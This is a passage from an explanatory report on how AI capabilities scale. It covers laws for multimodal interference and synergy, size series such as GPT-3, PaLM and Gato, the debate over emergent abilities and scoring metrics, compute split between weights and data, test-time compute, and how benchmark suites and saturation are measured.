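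If the law is right, interference in a small multi-task model is weak evidence of interference in a larger one. Gato had only about a twenty-fourth of the weights that the law predicts a model needs to overcome interference between speech and text. Even if training on many tasks caused its weak Atari scores, a larger model might not have the same problem. The largest PaLM-E lost much less language ability than the smaller versions, which is consistent with the law. But nobody fitted the law's constants for games or robots, so it can't show that a larger Gato would have benefited from its training mixture.

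### How much depends on the constant

Part of the conclusion follows from the form of the formula. Both competition terms shrink toward zero as models and data grow, while C stays the same, so a pair of modalities will eventually cross the barrier if and only if its C is positive. The prediction for each pair therefore depends on estimating C correctly, but C can only be estimated together with the competition terms, which are still large in small models.

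Small errors in C also move the barrier substantially. In the invented example, lowering C from 0.10 to 0.08 multiplies the minimum compute needed to cross the barrier by about six, and the model then needs 3.9 billion weights and 19.8 billion tokens.

The law also predicts only the average loss over the two modalities, so a joint model could get better at speech and slightly worse at text and still cross the barrier. A lower loss does not guarantee better scores on tasks. Seven modalities make 21 possible pairs, but Aghajanyan and colleagues tested only one pair at 30 billion weights.

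The barrier probably depends on the tasks and the architecture as well as on size and data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that simple tasks in one modality help the other, but that for complex tasks, competition for capacity outweighs this help. Sharing the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different positions, encouraged synergy. Giving each modality its own feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, reduced competition. A laboratory might therefore move the barrier by changing the architecture, without adding weights.

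### 457 models of images and text

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch on images and text. The models took both as input but produced only text, and most had between 300 million and 4 billion weights. Shukor and colleagues went back to the single-modality formula, counting image and text tokens together as D, and added no terms for synergy or competition.

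The fitted formula predicted the losses of held-out models with 8 billion weights with an average error of about 0.6%. Loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as in the GPT-3 research (an exponent of −0.049, compared with −0.048), and the rate hardly changed across four mixtures of captioned images, web pages with pictures and plain text. These results support the scaling claim for joint models, since adding images did not make the loss less predictable.

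The study does not settle whether the modalities help each other, because it had no matching models trained on one modality alone. With a fixed mixture, a constant synergy would lower the constant E, and competition would raise the coefficients A and B, so the simpler formula could fit equally well whether or not the 2023 law was right.

Shukor and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts models, which, like MultiModel, send each token through only some of their weights. Some experts came to handle mainly images and others mainly text, especially in the first and last layers. The advantage of these models over ordinary ones was largest at small sizes, and the gap closed as the models grew. This would be expected if modalities compete for capacity in small models, although the mixture-of-experts models also had more weights in total.

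The second result concerns Flamingo's shortcut of starting from an already trained language model. A model trained from scratch, with about a billion weights, needed fewer than 100 billion tokens to do as well on captions as one that took the shortcut, but it might need up to a trillion to do as well on plain text and illustrated web pages.

### Whether the data must be paired

Multimodal training data can be paired, like photographs with their captions, or unpaired, like photographs and unrelated articles. Unlike earlier studies, *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) varied the share of paired examples while keeping the amount of data in each modality fixed.

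In Ma and Narayanan's clearest experiment, a network received pictures and recordings of four digits. One of its tasks was to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum. If the picture shows 7 and the spoken digit is 5, the answer is 2. Knowing only the 7 doesn't help predict the answer, because all ten digits are still equally likely. Ma and Narayanan reserve the word synergy for information that exists only when both inputs are present.

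Extra unpaired pictures and recordings helped the network identify digits when one input was enough, but never helped with the sum. Paired data did help with the sum, but the network stayed at chance until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. A second task, judging whether a sentence was true of two photographs, also had a threshold, but the threshold varied from run to run.

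A constant C cannot describe this, because it implies that extra recordings help equally however many pictures the model has. For the sum, recordings and pictures are useless without each other. Ma and Narayanan's own law adds up four curves, one each for information found in both inputs, only in the first, only in the second, and only in the two combined. They fitted it to runs in which less than half the data were paired, then predicted the loss with fully paired data. The average error was 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for a version of the 2023 law extended to include pairing.

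That comparison makes the new law look somewhat better than it is. The 3.2% is for the best of sixteen variants, and the same variant's lead in predicting results on larger datasets was only 4.5% to 5.1%. Ma and Narayanan also kept model size fixed in each experiment, so they did not test how the barrier depends on size.

They also use "synergy" differently from Aghajanyan and colleagues, who mean any advantage of joint over separate training. The speech in the 30-billion-weight test consisted of podcasts, news and other recordings without transcripts, so the model crossed the barrier with unpaired data. The two findings are compatible. Speech and writing share vocabulary and grammar, which could help a model learn both, but a model that must combine a particular sound with a particular picture needs examples that contain both.

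### Laws for data mixtures

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, make the most direct correction to the 2023 law. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio, with up to 8.3 billion weights and 150 billion tokens, and predicted the loss on each modality separately. With two modalities and no repeated data, their law is:

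L = E + A / [N × e^(c(1 − h))]^α + B / [D × e^(v(1 − h))]^β

D counts only tokens of the modality being tested, and h is that modality's share of the mixture. The constant c measures how sharing the model's weights affects that modality, and v measures how much the other modality's data help or hinder it. Negative values of c and v make the model behave as if it had fewer weights or fewer tokens, respectively.

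For text trained alongside images, c is −0.46 and v is −0.56. A joint model trained on a half-and-half mixture should therefore do as well on text as a text-only model with about 80% as many weights, trained on about 76% as many text tokens.

This law has no constant term for synergy. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that with unlimited text and unlimited model size, adding images should not change the lowest possible loss on text. They would allow a constant only when the aim is to predict paired data jointly, since a picture makes its caption easier to predict. By this argument, the speech-and-text model's advantage may have been a real gain in learning speed that would fade as text became plentiful.

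Under the new law, as under the old one, interference shrinks as models and data grow. But because both constants for text with images are negative, the new law predicts that the interference will approach zero without ever becoming a benefit. Interference can still become a benefit when v is positive and c is negative, because a larger model then loses less from sharing its weights while still learning from the other modality's data.

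That seems to be the case for describing images. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated describing images from generating them, v for the effect of text was +0.40 for description and −0.72 for generation. The interference in their main result therefore came largely from generating images, which neither Flamingo nor the models of Shukor and colleagues did.

Sharing a model hurt audio most. When audio made up a tenth of the mixture, the model performed on it as if it had only 19% of its weights, compared with 66% for text at the same share. When images were repeated, the second pass was worth 63% as much as new images, the third 23% and the fifth only 3%. A laboratory that tries to overcome interference with a larger model may therefore run short of images and audio before it runs short of text.

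*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic about joint models. It argues that language dominates training while visual features adapt too little, so scaling amplifies the weaknesses of single modalities. The low exponent for images in the 2023 study would support this argument, but Khandelwal and colleagues found that image loss fell faster than text loss as models grew (α of at least 0.50 for images, against 0.34 for text). The two studies used different image tokens, data and architectures, so neither exponent is a fixed property of images.

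Khandelwal and colleagues tested their law on three larger or differently trained models, and eight of nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured loss. Competition over weights is the better-supported part of the law, because leaving out c raised the fitting error by 38%. Leaving out v barely changed the average error, and the estimate of how much images hinder text ranged from −0.04 to −0.58 depending on which model sizes were included in the fit.

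## Series of models of increasing size

Scaling laws predict loss, but most people want to know whether a larger model will add correctly, answer exam questions or play Pong. A more direct way to find out is to train models of several sizes with the same recipe and give them all the same tests. The GPT-3, PaLM and Gato papers report such comparisons, as does the paper on Google's Multi-Game Decision Transformers, which play 41 Atari games.

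### How a size series works

A laboratory fixes the architecture, the training data and the tests, and varies the number of weights. It plots each model's score against its size, usually on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the size by the same factor. If the points lie on a smooth curve, researchers can extend it to estimate the score of a model ten times as large.

Every model in a series learns from the same data, so differences between them are very probably due to size. Differences between GPT-2 and GPT-3 are harder to attribute to size because their training data also differed. Some settings still have to change as models grow. For the largest GPT-3 model, Brown and colleagues used about six times as much text per training step as for the smallest, and a tenth of the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.

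The reliability of an extrapolated curve depends partly on how many model sizes it is fitted to. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so at least three sizes are needed to detect that the trend isn't a straight line.

| Series | Weights | Number of sizes | Largest size divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 125 million to 175 billion | 8 | 1,400 |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 3 | 68 |
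| Gato | 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion | 3 | 15 |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformers | 10, 40 and 200 million | 3 | 20 |

GPT-3's series is by far the most informative of the four. The models' loss followed a power law in compute, with only small deviations, for two orders of magnitude beyond earlier research. Brown and colleagues also averaged the models' scores on 42 benchmarks. The average rose steadily with model size when prompts contained no worked examples and faster when prompts contained several, so larger models made better use of examples. They warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure.

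The sizes are also unevenly spaced. Up to 13 billion weights, each model is roughly two or three times the size of the one before, but the last is more than thirteen times the size. If a score is low at 13 billion and high at 175 billion, the series cannot show whether it rose gradually or suddenly. PaLM has the same problem, since its largest model is nearly nine times the size of its second largest.

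### Gato and the Atari models

For each size of Gato, Reed and colleagues averaged the expert-normalised scores within each domain and then across domains. Larger models scored clearly higher after training on the same number of tokens. This supports the scaling claim over a fifteenfold range of sizes.

But every task in that average was also in the training data. The curve would look the same if larger networks only had room for more separate skills, so it cannot show that they are more general. Showing that would require testing several sizes on held-out tasks, and Reed and colleagues tested their four held-out tasks at only one size, 364 million weights. They did fine-tune all three sizes to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes in simulation, and the larger models generally needed fewer demonstrations. But stacking was already among Gato's training tasks, so this result shows only that larger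 models adapt better to a close variation of a task they were trained on.

An average can also hide tasks that get worse. The average loss of Kim's separate Atari world models fell steadily with size, even though larger models predicted worse in six of the 26 games. Gato's single average could hide similar declines.

Lee and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence on generality. Their Atari models improved with each increase in size on the 41 training games. Larger models also did better on five held-out games, including Pong and Space Invaders, after fine-tuning on 1% of the usual amount of data. But the held-out games had the same screen format and controls as the training games, and Lee and colleagues caution that other kinds of generalisation remain untested.

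Because training took so long, they also trained each model only once and could not measure how much the scores varied by chance. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless summarises the result as a "power-law performance trend". A simple power law has two adjustable constants, so three points are a very weak test of it.

The Atari experiments also included a rival method, conservative Q-learning, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action. Lee and colleagues used it with a different kind of network, at sizes up to about 120 million weights. It did not improve with size on the training games, and larger versions did much worse on the held-out games. Increasing size therefore helps some training setups and harms others, which is why Branwen limited his hypothesis to architectures that scale.

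### Abilities that appear only in large models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects cases in which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and it also includes some techniques that only start to help at a certain model size. The table gives the size at which each ability appeared in the listed model family. Gopher is a DeepMind language model and LaMDA is a Google one.

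| Ability | Family | Weights | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
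| Telling whether a word has the same meaning twice (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Gaining from written-out reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Gaining from written-out steps in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

WiC had been one of GPT-3's clearest failures. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, scored near chance with 62 billion weights but clearly above it with 540 billion, so more scale was enough to beat chance. "PaLM: Scaling Language Modeling with Pathways" reported steep improvements at the largest size on many BIG-bench tasks. It covered only three sizes, so its results don't show whether performance jumped suddenly or rose steadily between 62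 and 540 billion weights.

PaLM's success on WiC shows that a failure at one size is weak evidence of a permanent limit, but it is no reason to expect larger models to overcome every failure. Wei and colleagues list dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and they think some abilities may never emerge.

The model size at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is built and trained. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion weights, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody tested these explanations separately, because training enough large models would have cost too much.

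### How the metric can create a jump

Loss can fall smoothly while a task score leaps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains most claims of emergence. Their argument starts from the probability p that the model gets one token right, which follows from the loss on that token:

p = e^(−loss)

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. Exact match gives credit only if all five tokens are right, so the expected score is p⁵ if errors are independent. A less strict metric counts the wrong tokens, and the expected number is 5 × (1 − p).

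| Loss per token | p | Exact match (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 30 percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, half as large an increase, adds 45 points. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 increases exact match only from 0.001% to 1%, so a model would probably score zero on a 50-question test at both values.

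Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four publicly available models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased, but performance improved smoothly when the team rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong symbols. With many more test problems, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance.

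Multiple-choice scoring can also create jumps. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.34 and a wrong one 0.36 gets no credit, while a slightly larger model that reverses the two numbers gets full credit. If many questions have similar margins, a small improvement can turn many wrong answers into right ones at once. The Brier score avoids this by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under this measure.

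In a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, more than 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. This figure alone does not show that the grading caused the jumps in performance. Most of the models were not publicly available, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore their answers, and they confirmed for only some of the tasks that the jumps vanished under other metrics. The share would also be high if most BIG-bench tasks used those two grading methods.

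Their calculation also assumes independent errors, which they acknowledge is false, since a forgotten carry in an addition problem can spoil several digits. Still, the formula reproduces the shape of the arithmetic results well, and the rescored answers do not depend on it. The exact-match metric very probably explains most of GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic. Exact match is still a reasonable metric, because an accountant, for example, needs the whole sum to be right. A jump from 3% to 77% therefore matters in practice even if its cause is gradual.

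### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved with size among small models while task scores stayed flat. They thought the metric did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. But multiple-choice grading can also create jumps, so settling the question required a smoother measure of performance on the same tasks.

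*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, applied such measures to MMLU and to C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. They tested models at intermediate points in training and recorded accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

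(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75

and a perfect model scores 0. If accuracy were hiding steady progress, the other two measures should have improved gradually from the start. Instead, all three began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain threshold.

This is good evidence that some sudden improvements do not come from the metric. The models need not change abruptly, since a long flat stretch followed by a steady climb would also fit the finding. In either case, a forecast based only on models in the flat stretch would fail. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

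Some tasks might also require a minimum depth. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only with enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. It shows that a threshold can exist whatever the metric, but it does not show that a depth requirement caused the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that some genuine discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

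### Predicting task scores from small models

Many researchers now predict task scores in two steps. They use a scaling law to estimate the loss of a larger model, then convert that loss into a score with a second curve fitted to smaller models. In the five-token example, the second curve would be e^(−5 × loss), but for a real task nobody knows the right formula in advance.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on this second step. Scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Some of the other 61% might still be predictable with a different curve, but a laboratory that assumed a linear trend without checking would be wrong more often than not.

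When Brown and colleagues tested the GPT-3 series on LAMBADA, a fill-in-the-blank format with worked examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised the largest model's by about 10%. Someone who had tested only the smallest model would have rejected the format that worked best for the largest.

Scores can even fall as models get larger. According to Wei and colleagues, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods on TruthfulQA. On a multiple-choice version of the test, small Gopher models did no better than chance, but the one with 280 billion weights scored more than 20% above chance. Extending GPT-3's trend would have wrongly predicted that Gopher's scores would fall with size.

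More recent work gives more support for a link between loss and ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if researchers change the model's size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It also concludes that choosing metrics carefully reduces irregular scaling but does not eliminate it. These results are compatible with the 39% figure, since the relation between loss and score can be stable without being linear.

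Kim found a similar link in Atari. In three of four games, players did significantly better in the real game when they had trained inside the world model with lower loss. In the fourth, KungFuMaster, even small world models were good enough, and the choice of world model made no difference.

Developers usually try to improve their training data between models, and once the data changes, they can no longer rely on the old curve relating loss to score. If every small model scores at chance, their scores also can't be used to estimate where improvement will start. A smoother metric helps if it detects progress that the original metric misses, but Du and colleagues found no such progress on MMLU at losses above their threshold.

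### Too little data for their size

The models in the early size series were also trained on too few tokens for their size, a flaw that became clear only in 2022. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a text model with 70 billion weights, using about as much compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion. For the same compute, a model with a quarter of the weights can train on about four times as many tokens.

Whether it helps to trade model size for data depends on where the loss comes from. In the law that DeepMind introduced with Chinchilla, one term shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the training data grows. In an invented example, the size term is 0.05, the data term is 0.25, and both exponents are 0.3. Using a quarter as many weights raises the size term to 0.076, but using four times as much data lowers the data term to 0.165. The avoidable loss falls from 0.30 to 0.24 with the same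 training compute. According to Wei and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers concluded that earlier work had underestimated how much data large models needed.

The table shows how differently developers had divided their compute. The figures for Gopher and Chinchilla are estimates from their size and compute.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest | 125 million | 300 billion | 2,400 |
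| GPT-3, second largest | 13 billion | 300 billion | 23 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | About 300 billion | 1.1 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Over 1 trillion | Roughly 20 |
| Gato | 1.18 billion | 520 billion | 440 |

Brown and colleagues trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same 300 billion tokens. This sensibly isolated the effect of size, but it gave the largest model far less data per weight than Chinchilla had. The curve of performance against size therefore probably understates what OpenAI could have gained by increasing size and data together. A flattening at the largest sizes could reflect too little data rather than a limit to scaling.

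Lack of data does not explain every failure of the early models. Given one example, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than chance on WiC. PaLM succeeded with about five times Chinchilla's compute, though it was trained on very little data for its size.

Gato, by contrast, had hundreds of tokens per weight, because DeepMind kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. The largest Atari model of Lee and colleagues similarly had almost 160 billion tokens of recordings for 200 million weights. Both models very likely had too few weights for the amount of data, although many of the tokens came from repeated or similar scenes. Chinchilla's finding that large models had too many weights for their data therefore applies to GPT-3 and PaLM but not to Gato.

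### What "scale" refers to since 2024

In all four series, scale meant the number of weights and the training compute that went with it. Even in 2022 there were signs that performance also depended on other factors. OpenAI's InstructGPT used human feedback and reinforcement learning to improve models after pretraining. Wei and colleagues note that human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to much larger models across a broad set of uses.

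Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into this later stage. OpenAI trained o1 (2024) by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats such reasoning models separately and links their ability to do multi-step tasks to larger-scale reinforcement learning and to search while the model is answering. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so a model can get better at mathematics without getting better at predicting web text. A curve that predicts task scores from pretraining loss would not account for that improvement.

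The compute that a model uses while answering is known as test-time compute. Producing a token takes about two operations for each weight, so the cost of an answer is roughly

2 × weights × tokens written

A model with 175 billion weights needs about 3.5 × 10¹² operations to write 10 tokens and 3.5 × 10¹⁵ to write 10,000, so the compute used for an answer can grow a thousandfold without any change to the weights. Writing out steps also lets a model use the result of one step as input to the next, which could overcome some limits on what it can work out in a single pass through its layers.

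Another way to use test-time compute is to generate many answers. If each attempt has a 3% chance of being right and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of finding one in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The 3% is about the same as the earlier exact-match score for five tokens at p = 0.5. A model that seemed unable to do the task can therefore succeed nearly every time without getting larger.

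A model often repeats the same mistake, so its attempts are not independent and the gain from extra attempts is usually smaller than independence would imply. The gain also depends on being able to check the answer. A program can verify a sum or run code, but few programs can reliably pick the best of 100 essays. More test-time compute should therefore help some tasks much more than others. A new size series would need to fix the number of attempts and the length of the reasoning to isolate the effect of adding weights.

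## Benchmarks that measure breadth

Most claims about the breadth of a model's abilities rest on average scores, such as GPT-3's average on 42 benchmarks. These averages usually come from a benchmark suite, a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring each task and combining the scores into one number.

### Four choices behind one number

A suite score is a weighted average of rescaled task scores:

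suite score = Σ weight × (score − zero) / (full marks − zero)

The designers choose the tasks, their weights, and what counts as zero and as full marks.

Leaving out hard tasks raises the average. Lee and colleagues used only Atari games in which DQN, the DeepMind agent that learned each game separately, had clearly beaten random play. This was reasonable because their training data came from DQN's own play, but their average of 126% of human level omits the games that DQN could not learn.

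How a benchmark weights its tasks matters most when the tasks differ in size. SuperGLUE weights its eight language tasks equally, so each of the 146 questions in its pronoun test counts nearly 70 times as much as one of the roughly 10,000 in its largest reading test. MMLU has 14,042 exam questions in its test set, covering 57 subjects, and 1,534 of them are on professional law. Law therefore makes up 11% of an average over questions but less than 2% of an average over subjects.

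SuperGLUE does not subtract the score that guessing would earn, so a model gains points even on tasks where it does no better than chance. GPT-3 scored 49.4 on WiC, where guessing earns 50, and this still contributed about 6 points to its average of 71.8.

On a benchmark, 100% can mean a perfect score or a person's score. Atari games have no common maximum, so researchers usually use a person's score. This human-normalised score works like Gato's expert-normalised score, except that 100% is a human player's score instead of a specialist's.

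Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about DQN, describes the human player as a professional games tester. The gap between the random and human scores varies enormously between games. *Atari-5* (2022) lists scores of −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for the human in Double Dunk, so one extra point raises the normalised score by 47 percentage points, compared with 0.002 percentage points in Asteroids.

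### How the mean and the median can disagree

The random and human scores in this table are the real ones from *Atari-5*. The two agents are invented.

| Game | Random | Human | Agent A | Agent B | A, normalised (%) | B, normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.72 | 30.5 | 400 | 40 | 1,384 | 133 |
| Boxing | 0.05 | 12.1 | 6 | 15 | 49 | 124 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 29.6 | 15 | 30 | 51 | 101 |
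| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 22 | 69 |
| Gopher | 257.6 | 2,412.5 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 81 | 104 |
| Mean | | | | | 317 | 106 |
| Median | | | | | 51 | 104 |

Agent A's mean is three times Agent B's, but its median is half of B's. Most people would call B the broader player, because A is superb at Breakout and worse than the tester at everything else. But the median can also hide failures, since B's median would stay the same even if B scored no better than random in Frostbite.

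A third summary, the capped mean, counts any score above 100% as 100%. It gives A 61% and B 94%. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, used it to compare DeepMind agents on 57 Atari games, and the ranking of two real agents reversed:

| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (%) | 5,662 | 4,766 |
| Median (%) | 2,382 | 1,933 |
| Capped mean (%) | 89.9 | 100 |
| Games above the human score | 51 | 57 |

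MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 points to its mean. It did no better than random play in Venture. The capped mean is the best of the three for judging breadth, though it doesn't measure progress beyond the human score.

Scores also vary by chance from one training run to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that a reliable median score on a 26-game version of the suite would take 50 to 100 training runs, far more than most research projects can run. One algorithm's median from 5 runs differed from its median from 100 runs by more than a third of its claimed lead over a rival.

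### The human in "human level"

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Atari suite and compared programs with a beginner who had never played Atari 2600 games. In Asterix, the beginner scored 620 and the best learning program scored 987. Later researchers adopted a human score of 8,503 for the same game. With random play set at 0% and the human score at 100%, the program reaches 210% of human level measured against the beginner, but 9% measured against the later score.

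Atari scores are usually scaled so that a human tester's score is 100%, but the tester is far from the best human player. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) collected world records for 58 games, and the median record is about 4,400% on this scale. Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200%, well above the tester. When the paper set 100% at the world record instead, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

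They also found that scores depend on the time allowed. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. Several strong agents had almost identical scores there only because all of them were still playing when time ran out.

Language suites have the same problem. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced MMLU, reported 34.5% for paid online workers without special training and estimated 89.8% for experts in each subject. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, above the online workers but far below the estimate for experts.

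### The suites used on the early models

Bellemare and colleagues wanted varied, interesting tasks designed by someone other than AI researchers, who might unconsciously favour their own methods. They tuned their programs on 5 games, then tested them on 50 others drawn at random from 123 eligible ones. The programs practised each test game for 5,000 rounds before evaluation, so this was a good test of whether a design works on new games, but not of whether a trained network does.

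Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human baseline in all 57 games of the Atari suite, eight years after the suite appeared. It used one algorithm but trained separate weights for each game. It passed the baseline in Skiing last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed.

Meta-World, which supplied 45 of Gato's tasks, has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. According to *Meta-World* (2019), the benchmark's multi-task tests measure whether a model can learn many tasks at once "without accounting for generalization to new tasks". A separate test, ML45, trains a model on 45 tasks and tests it on the other 5. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised version, keeps this division and scores both kinds of test by average success rate. A paper that reports high Meta-World performance may therefore not have tested its model on any new tasks.

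There is no human baseline, but the benchmark includes hand-written programs for every task. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) reports that with 150 steps per attempt, these programs succeeded more than 90% of the time on only 42 of the 50 tasks. With 200 steps, they did so on all 50. Their success rate on the disassembly task rose from 50% to 91%, so a model's low score on that task with 150 steps might be due to the step limit rather than a lack of skill.

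GLUE (2018) was meant to reward general language understanding rather than skill at one task. Its score is an average over nine tasks, including judging grammar and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its human baseline in little more than a year, and many of the same researchers made a harder successor, SuperGLUE. MMLU tests knowledge rather than sentence understanding, using four-option questions on subjects from school mathematics to medicine. BIG-bench is the broadest of the four, with tasks contributed by more than 400 researchers. Its organisers also asked human raters to attempt the tasks and reported both their average and best scores.

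The best-known image benchmark used to test Flamingo is VQAv2, which has about 1.1 million questions about photographs. Models could score well on its predecessor without using the images, because "tennis" was the right answer to about 41% of questions that asked which sport a picture showed. VQAv2 therefore pairs similar photographs that have different answers to the same question. Ten people answered each question, and a model gets full credit if at least three of them gave its answer. With 32 examples, Flamingo scored 67.6, while the best specialist model scored 80.2. On OK-VQA, a smaller benchmark whose questions need outside knowledge, Flamingo scored 57.8 and the best specialist model scored 54.4.

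| Suite | Year | Size | Human score | Early model score | First model above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | 2012 | 55 games, later 57 | Games tester, set at 100% | At least 75% in 29 of 49 games (DQN, 2015) | 2020, in all 57 games |
| VQAv2 | 2017 | 1.1 million questions | About 83, on the earlier version | About 62 | 2022 |
| GLUE | 2018 | 9 tasks | 87.1 | About 70 | 2019 |
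| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 8 tasks | 89.8 | 69.0 (BERT-Large) | Early 2021 |
| Meta-World | 2019 | 50 tasks | None | About 36% on all 50 | Not applicable |
| MMLU | 2020 | 57 subjects | 34.5 (online workers), 89.8 (experts, estimated) | 43.9 (GPT-3) | 2020 for the workers, late 2023 for the experts |
| BIG-bench | 2022 | 204 tasks | Average and best raters | Mostly below the average rater | 2022 for the average rater (PaLM) |

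The intervals range from less than a year to eight years and depend heavily on which people set the human scores. Meta-World has no human score, but in 2022 Gato's developers reached 96.6% on its 50 tasks with a small single-domain network.

### Measuring saturation

Passing the human score doesn't make a benchmark useless, because one model may still be clearly better than another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point where the top models are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. To measure it, they compare the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

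uncertainty = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

saturation index = e^(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

Here n is the number of test questions. An index near 1 means that the differences among the top five scores are small relative to the uncertainty. For example, if the scores are 90% and 88% on a test with 10,000 questions, the uncertainty is 4.4 points. The 2-point gap is less than half of that, and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation.

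Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. That count depends on their formula for the uncertainty, which divides by the square root of n, whereas the standard formula divides by n. They chose the square root to stop a few enormous test sets from dominating. With the standard formula, the uncertainty in the example is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero, so the two scores would count as clearly different. When they tried the standard formula on the benchmarks, the order stayed nearly the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same one of five saturation categories. The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than the count of 29.

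The index also omits half of the definition. It would be just as high if five models were all stuck at 20%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model might end it.

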